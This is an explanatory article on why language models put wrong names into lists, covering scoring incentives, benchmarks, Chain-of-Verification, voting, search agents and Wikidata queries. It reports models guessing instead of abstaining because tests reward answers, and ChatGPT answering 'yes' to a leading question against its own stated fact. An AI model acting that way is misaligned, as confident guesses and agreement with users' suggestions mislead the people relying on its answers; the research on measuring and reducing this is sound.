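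An ordinary penalty for wrong answers does not stop a model from listing a name it is confident about. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and the model gives Bloomberg a 95% chance of belonging on the list. Including him has an expected value of 0.8 points by the model's estimate, but he does not belong, so the model loses 3. The penalty would have to exceed 19 points before the model left him out, and it would then also leave out every correct name with a confidence below 95%. Repeated penalties during training could lower the model's confidence in wrong names like this, but only if it can learn what distinguishes them from correct ones. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training suggests that this is difficult for associated hallucinations.

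### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For the Nature version, they tested four models from late 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also added a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1. The remaining responses were abstentions.

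| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy alone would not use it. When the question stated the penalty, the check raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. Scores also rose at zero, but that gain has little to do with abstention because the researchers had replaced the check there with a prompt to choose the better of two answers.

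Telling the models the penalty was not enough to make them cautious. Without the check, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Is the reward really the cause?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the most radical objection, arguing that a transformer has to generate a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so it can only guess, whatever the reward. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that promote this kind of response by default. Some models also decline to answer most of the questions on a test.

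It is harder to show that scoring rules caused the guessing in a particular model. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, cautions that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models and training methods a developer keeps. A model may also guess because it lacks the fact and has not learned to recognise this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but don't separate them in an experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind of question, but an honest answer to one would differ from an honest answer to the other.

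*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on models that reason before answering, treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that randomly assign different reward rules and measure hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. The scoring argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but until someone runs these experiments, it remains unclear how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from those tests.

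Yona, Geva and Matias doubt that better incentives would be enough (*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, 2026). They conjecture that models cannot tell their true answers from their false ones well enough to abstain only on the false ones. A model can fail at this even if its confidence is accurate on average. For example, if it reports 60% confidence in every answer and 60% are correct, its confidence is well calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

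One simulation used a model with an error rate of 25% and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. A developer may reasonably decide that losing half the correct answers is worse than leaving the errors in. That would explain why models guess even if nobody rewarded guessing itself.

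Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should express doubt in proportion to its uncertainty instead of withholding uncertain answers. A chatbot could then list the legislator as "possibly" born in New York when its confidence is low. This would not help with errors the model makes with high confidence. They call these honest mistakes and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. The error about Bloomberg seems to be an exception, since the model already has his correct birthplace.

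### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong guesses, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that are not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that declines every question scores 0%.
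- The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones.

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its two scores imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 10%. So when it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time.

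Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that about 59% of its answers were correct and 5% were wrong. It would rank well behind Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy, although it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it answered more questions correctly or declined more.

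These scores are much better than those of a year earlier. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of 20, which implies that it answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

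SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of an OpenAI test, has 1,000 short factual questions. Google scores models by F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This penalises wrong guesses only mildly, since a guess is worth making whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60%, for example, gains from any guess with a better than 30% chance of being right.

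Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own version of the *SimpleQA Verified* test, found that models differ widely in how often they abstain. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their best guess. Among the models it retested, abstentions fell from an average of 15% to less than 1%. Abstention therefore depends heavily on the instructions and not just on what a model has learned. Readers can also learn almost nothing from Epoch AI's newer scores about how often a model would decline if a user simply asked the question.

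About 18% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified concern politics, and 20% have a person as the answer. But the questions were selected to be difficult for earlier models, so the error rates are probably higher than for everyday questions. Both benchmarks mostly test single answers, and neither separates associated hallucinations from other errors.

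## Which checks take the wrong names out of a list?

Even the best models of late 2026 get some answers wrong, so anyone who needs a reliable list has to check the names. The easiest check, which needs no outside source, is to ask the model about each name separately and delete the people born elsewhere. ChatGPT, for example, gave Bloomberg's birthplace correctly when asked directly.

### Chain-of-Verification

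Dhuliawala and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called Chain-of-Verification, in which a single model does all the work:

1. It drafts an answer to the user's request.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?"
3. It answers these questions, preferably without the draft in its prompt.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected list.

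They tested it on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, using 56 requests that varied the profession and the city, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The correct answers came from the database Wikidata.

They compared three versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that also contained the draft. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt.

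| Answer | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without a check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint version | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step version | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored version | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Over all 56 requests, these averages amount to about 33 correct and 165 wrong names in the drafts, and about 21 correct and 38 wrong names after the two-step check. The check removed more than three quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the correct ones. The two-step and factored versions differ by only about six wrong names, too few to show which is better.

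Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, but how much it matters depends on the quality of the draft. Let π be the share of names in the draft that are correct, k the chance that the check keeps a correct name, and w the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If the final step adds no new names, then

precision after the check = πk / (πk + (1 − π)w)

In the two-step test, π was 0.17, k was about 0.64 and w was about 0.23. These values fit the model's accuracy of about 70% on questions about single names. A model with that accuracy would keep about 70% of the correct names and at most 30% of the wrong ones, because a wrong name stays on the list only if the model's wrong answer about the birthplace happens to be the city in the request.

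Now suppose the same check runs on a better draft, in which 75 of 100 names are correct. This example is invented, but GPT-4o's precision on MoNaCo's intermediate lists was about as high. Precision would rise to 89%, but the check would delete 27 correct names along with 19 wrong ones. Newer models presumably also answer the check questions better, so they would delete fewer correct names.

The method helped less on a second set of 55 requests, based on Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films. The factored version raised precision there from 12% to 22%.

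Telling a model to think step by step did not work. With this instruction, Llama 2 70B Chat gave more wrong names per list on the birthplace questions, up from 3.9 to 8.9, and its precision fell from 12% to 8%. The same instruction had worked in the snowballing test about senators, where "no" was always right, but no single answer is right for every list request.

### Why an open question works better

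A user could also check a name by asking "Was she born in New York?" instead of "Where was she born?" Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to answer yes to such questions whether or not the suggested fact was right. It correctly gave Washington, D.C. as the birthplace of John F. Kennedy Jr., but when they asked whether he was born in Boston, it answered "Yes". In the same answer, it said that he was born in a Washington hospital and that the Kennedy family is closely associated with Boston.

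On the Wikipedia categories, open questions led to a precision of 22% and yes-or-no questions to 19% when each question had its own prompt. With the joint version, both reached 15%. The measured advantage of open questions is therefore small, and it comes from a test that was not about birthplaces.

An open question may work better than a yes-or-no question because the yes-or-no question puts "New York" back into the prompt, where it can again support the wrong answer. The open question contains only the person and the relation. It may also help that the open question asks for the city after the name, which is the order most biographies use.

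The number of possible answers also affects how many names a check removes. A model that doesn't know where a councillor was born may still answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question about half the time, which keeps her on the list. If it has to name a city, it could name any of hundreds, and nearly all of them would remove her. Open questions therefore remove more wrong names, but they also remove correct ones when the model is guessing.

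After answering an open question, the model must also compare its answer with the original claim. ChatGPT gave Trump's birthplace as Queens, New York City. If it had answered only "Queens", it would have needed to recognise that Queens is in New York before deciding whether to keep him on the list. In a test on biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues used a separate prompt for this comparison, which raised the share of statements that an automatic fact-checker could support from 63.7% to 71.4%.

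### Why the model should not see its draft

A model may repeat a draft's errors if the draft is still in the prompt. For example, González and Nori (2023), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 to list 20 politicians born in Chicago and then list their birthplaces. GPT-4 gave only ten names, including Nancy Pelosi and Bobby Rush, and listed Chicago as the birthplace of all ten.

They then asked for the birthplaces of the same ten people in a separate prompt, which contained all ten names but no longer mentioned that these people were supposed to come from Chicago. GPT-4 now placed four of them outside Chicago, including Pelosi in Baltimore and Rush in Albany, Georgia. This is only one example, but it agrees with the weaker results of the joint version in the table above.

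A chatbot user can do this by opening a new conversation for the check. Asking "Are you sure?" below the original list leaves both the list and the request in the prompt.

### Later tests of self-checking

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar procedure on newer models. The requests combined ten occupations, including politician, with American cities. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the draft and answered each check question five times, and a name stayed on the list if at least three of the answers confirmed it. Different models then wrote the final answer from the remaining names.

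When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answer, 65.9% of its claims were correct, compared with 19.4% when it answered alone. The check accounts for only part of this gain, because the much larger 70B model wrote the draft. Precision reached 84.7% when the 70B model also wrote the final answer, and 86.0% with PIC-LM, an 8B model trained to add nothing to the statements it receives. The difference between the last two results is well within the margin of error.

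The researchers left out requests that had no names left after the check, and they did not measure recall on this task. The figures therefore do not show how many correct names the check deleted.

One of their examples closely resembles the Bloomberg case. Asked for politicians born in Phoenix, Arizona, the 70B model listed John McCain, Barry Goldwater and Kyrsten Sinema. McCain represented Arizona in the Senate but was born at a naval base in the Panama Canal Zone. Four of the five answers to the check question gave the naval base, and one gave Phoenix, so the vote removed him. Sinema was also removed, which left only Goldwater on the list.

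The final step then added a wrong name. Given a list that contained only Goldwater, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that notable politicians born in Phoenix include Goldwater and Sandra Day O'Connor, a former Supreme Court justice who was born in El Paso, Texas. PIC-LM named only Goldwater. A simpler solution is to have ordinary software print the remaining names. He and colleagues accept that this may be enough if only accuracy matters, but they wanted a method that could also write flowing text.

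Voting helps when the model is usually right about a person, but not when it is likely to repeat the same error. If each answer has a 20% chance of repeating the error, as the single wrong answer about McCain might suggest, a wrong name wins at least three of five votes about 6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, the wrong name wins about 94% of the time, compared with 80% when the model is asked once.

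Self-checking also helped much less with questions from QAMPARI, such as which book had illustrations by Pauline Baynes. Precision on these questions never exceeded 27.2%, whichever model wrote the final answer. A model can answer verification questions only from what it has learned, and many of these facts are probably rarer in training text than the birthplaces of well-known politicians.

These experiments did not test whether models that reason before answering are better at checking their own lists. However, He et al. had three reasoning models write a text from supplied statements without adding or omitting any, a task that resembles the final step. These 32-billion-parameter models scored about the same as 8-billion-parameter models that do not reason.

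DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on MoNaCo, which is more encouraging, but R1 may have recalled more correct names rather than deleted more wrong ones. It is still unclear how well a reasoning model removes people like Bloomberg from its own draft.

### What a web search can fix

A search can supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training. It can also correct errors that the model confidently repeats, because the evidence comes from outside the model's weights. In the biography test, Llama 65B with Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall than PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts, which matters for lists that include little-known councillors.

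Checking one name by search is easy if a reliable page states the birthplace. Collecting a whole list is harder, because the chatbot has to find every member and may have to combine many pages. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, studied this task with search agents, which are systems that let a model decide what to search for and which pages to open. They found several kinds of failure:

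- The agent did not split the request into enough separate searches, so it missed part of the answer.
- It gave up after a failed search and answered from incomplete results or from memory.
- It misread a relevant page, or used a true statement that did not fit the question.

Each of these could affect a list of politicians. An agent that searches for New York but not for its five boroughs might miss people whose biographies mention only Brooklyn. One that falls back on memory could again include Bloomberg because of his association with the city. And a page headed "Politicians from New York" might include people who only worked there, so an agent that copied it exactly could still get a question about birthplaces wrong.

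These errors are hard to spot because the answer may come with a link. To verify a name, a reader has to open the linked page and find a sentence that states the relation in the question. A page that merely mentions Bloomberg and New York is no better evidence than the co-occurrence that probably caused the error.

### How well agents collect complete lists

Wong and colleagues wrote 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that each asked agents to fill in a table. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, a total of 533 rows. The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer completely from memory. In a sample of 100 tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task.

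The main score is the percentage of tables with no errors or omissions. The best system, in which OpenAI's o3 divided the work among several agents, scored 5.1%. People working alone scored 20%, but only ten took part, with two tasks each.

This standard is very strict. The English tables contain 939 facts on average. If an agent got each fact right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, it would complete such a table without error only about 39% of the time. The scores for partial success are more useful for judging a list of names:

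| | o3 with several agents | People working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tables without any error | 5.1% | 20.0% |
| F1 for whole rows | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F1 for single cells | 57.3% | 82.4% |

Recall was clearly lower than precision in every part of the test, so the agents' main weakness was leaving out correct items. Dividing the work among several agents raised every tested model's row score by 2 to 7 points.

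Repeated attempts still left errors in most tables. When the researchers ran the model Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each task and counted only its best attempt, the cell score came close to 80%, but the model completed fewer than 20% of the tables without error. Picking the best attempt also required the answer key, which an ordinary user does not have.

The models in this test date from July 2025 or earlier, so today's agents would probably score higher. The same caution applies to *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which requires agents to collect many items and reason over several steps. Agents succeeded on an average of 2.39% of its tasks.

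*DeepSearchQA* (2026) also asks for complete lists and names two further difficulties. Agents must recognise duplicates, since "Michael Bloomberg" and "Michael R. Bloomberg" would otherwise count as two politicians. They must also decide when to stop searching without knowing how many members are missing.

The most recent score comes from OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to AI models. It ran four models on DeepSearchQA with different search services and limits on the number of searches. As of 14 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with an accuracy of 77.0%, using the search service Parallel and the highest search limit, 25 turns. This score suggests that a current agent, given enough searches, can often find a complete list. The tasks and scoring differ from WideSearch, so the gap between 5.1% and 77.0% doesn't measure one year's progress.

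Agents score much lower on scientific literature. In *TaxoBench* (2026), agents had to find the papers that experts cited on a topic. The best agent in the main test, o3, found 20.9% of them. Newer agents found up to 25.1%, but mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Asking an agent for the most complete list of politicians possible carries the same risk. The comparison is loose, though, because experts choose which papers to cite, whereas a birthplace is a matter of record.

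### Asking a database

Wikidata stores facts in a form that software can search directly. It gives every person, place and occupation a number beginning with Q, and every relation a number beginning with P. The following query asks for politicians born in New York City:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P106 wd:Q82955 .
  ?person wdt:P19  wd:Q60 .
}
```

The Wikidata query returns only people whose occupation (P106) is politician (Q82955) and whose place of birth (P19) is New York City (Q60). If Wikidata gives only Boston as someone's birthplace, the query excludes that person, however many documents link them to New York. The query can also find little-known legislators whom a chatbot would leave out.

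But this query is too narrow. It looks for an exact match, so it misses anyone whose entry gives Queens as the place of birth. Wikidata records separately that Queens lies in New York City, using the relation P131, which links a place to the administrative area that contains it. A better second condition follows that relation:

```
?person wdt:P19/wdt:P131* wd:Q60 .
```

The asterisk means "any number of steps, including none". The condition now covers people whose listed birthplace is New York City, Queens, or a smaller place that Wikidata assigns to Queens. It still misses people whose entry gives only the state of New York as their birthplace, because the query moves from smaller places to larger ones.

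The wider condition can also include people whom some users would leave out. For example, it would include a politician born in Brooklyn in 1850, although Brooklyn was a separate city until 1898. The occupation condition can leave out people who belong on the list, such as a legislator whose entry lists only "lawyer". A query applies its conditions exactly, so the user has to decide what they should be.

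### When the answer key is wrong

Wikidata is also incomplete. If a legislator's entry lacks a birthplace, the query leaves her out even if she was born in the city. This matters most when researchers use such a query to grade a chatbot, because they will count her name as an error.

Suppose that a chatbot lists ten names, six of which are correct, and that Wikidata has no birthplace for one of those six (an invented example). The measured precision is 50% instead of 60%. In general, if a share g of the correct names is missing from the answer key,

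measured precision = true precision × (1 − g)

The 17% precision that Dhuliawala and colleagues measured could therefore be somewhat too low. But gaps alone are unlikely to explain such a low figure, because more than two thirds of the correct names would have to be missing for the true precision to exceed 50%. Requiring an exact match on the city would also lower the measured precision, since everyone recorded under Queens or Brooklyn would count as wrong.

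He and colleagues instead graded their birthplace lists with Google Search, accepting a claim if at least one of the first ten results supported it. This avoids the gaps in Wikidata, but a false statement on a single page can make a wrong name look correct. The false pardons of 2024 show how such statements get onto the web.

Someone who checks a chatbot's list against Wikidata can therefore keep a name if its entry gives a birthplace in the city. If the entry gives a birthplace elsewhere, they should remove the name, provided that the entry isn't about a namesake. If there is no entry, or the entry gives no birthplace, they need to check another source.

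### Choosing a check

| Check | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about each name in a new conversation | one question per name | confident errors and missing members |
| Take a majority of five answers | five answers per name | errors that the model makes most of the time, and missing members |
| Search the web for each name | a reliable page and someone to read it | false or misread pages, and missing members |
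| Have an agent collect the list | many searches and time to check its sources | omissions, duplicates and misread pages |
| Query Wikidata | a recorded relation and a correct query | people whose entries are missing, incomplete or wrong |

For Bloomberg, any of these checks would probably work. For obscure councillors, the model's own answers are the weakest evidence, and a user should rely on official biographies or election records. It makes sense to start with a Wikidata query, which can also find missing members, and then search for the people whose birthplace Wikidata does not give. Lists of current candidates are an exception, because the election authority's official list is more complete and more up to date than Wikidata.

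None of the checks can settle who counts as a member of a group, such as whether the senator with a Jewish father and a Methodist upbringing counts as Jewish. The user has to choose a rule for membership first, because that rule determines which question to ask about each name.
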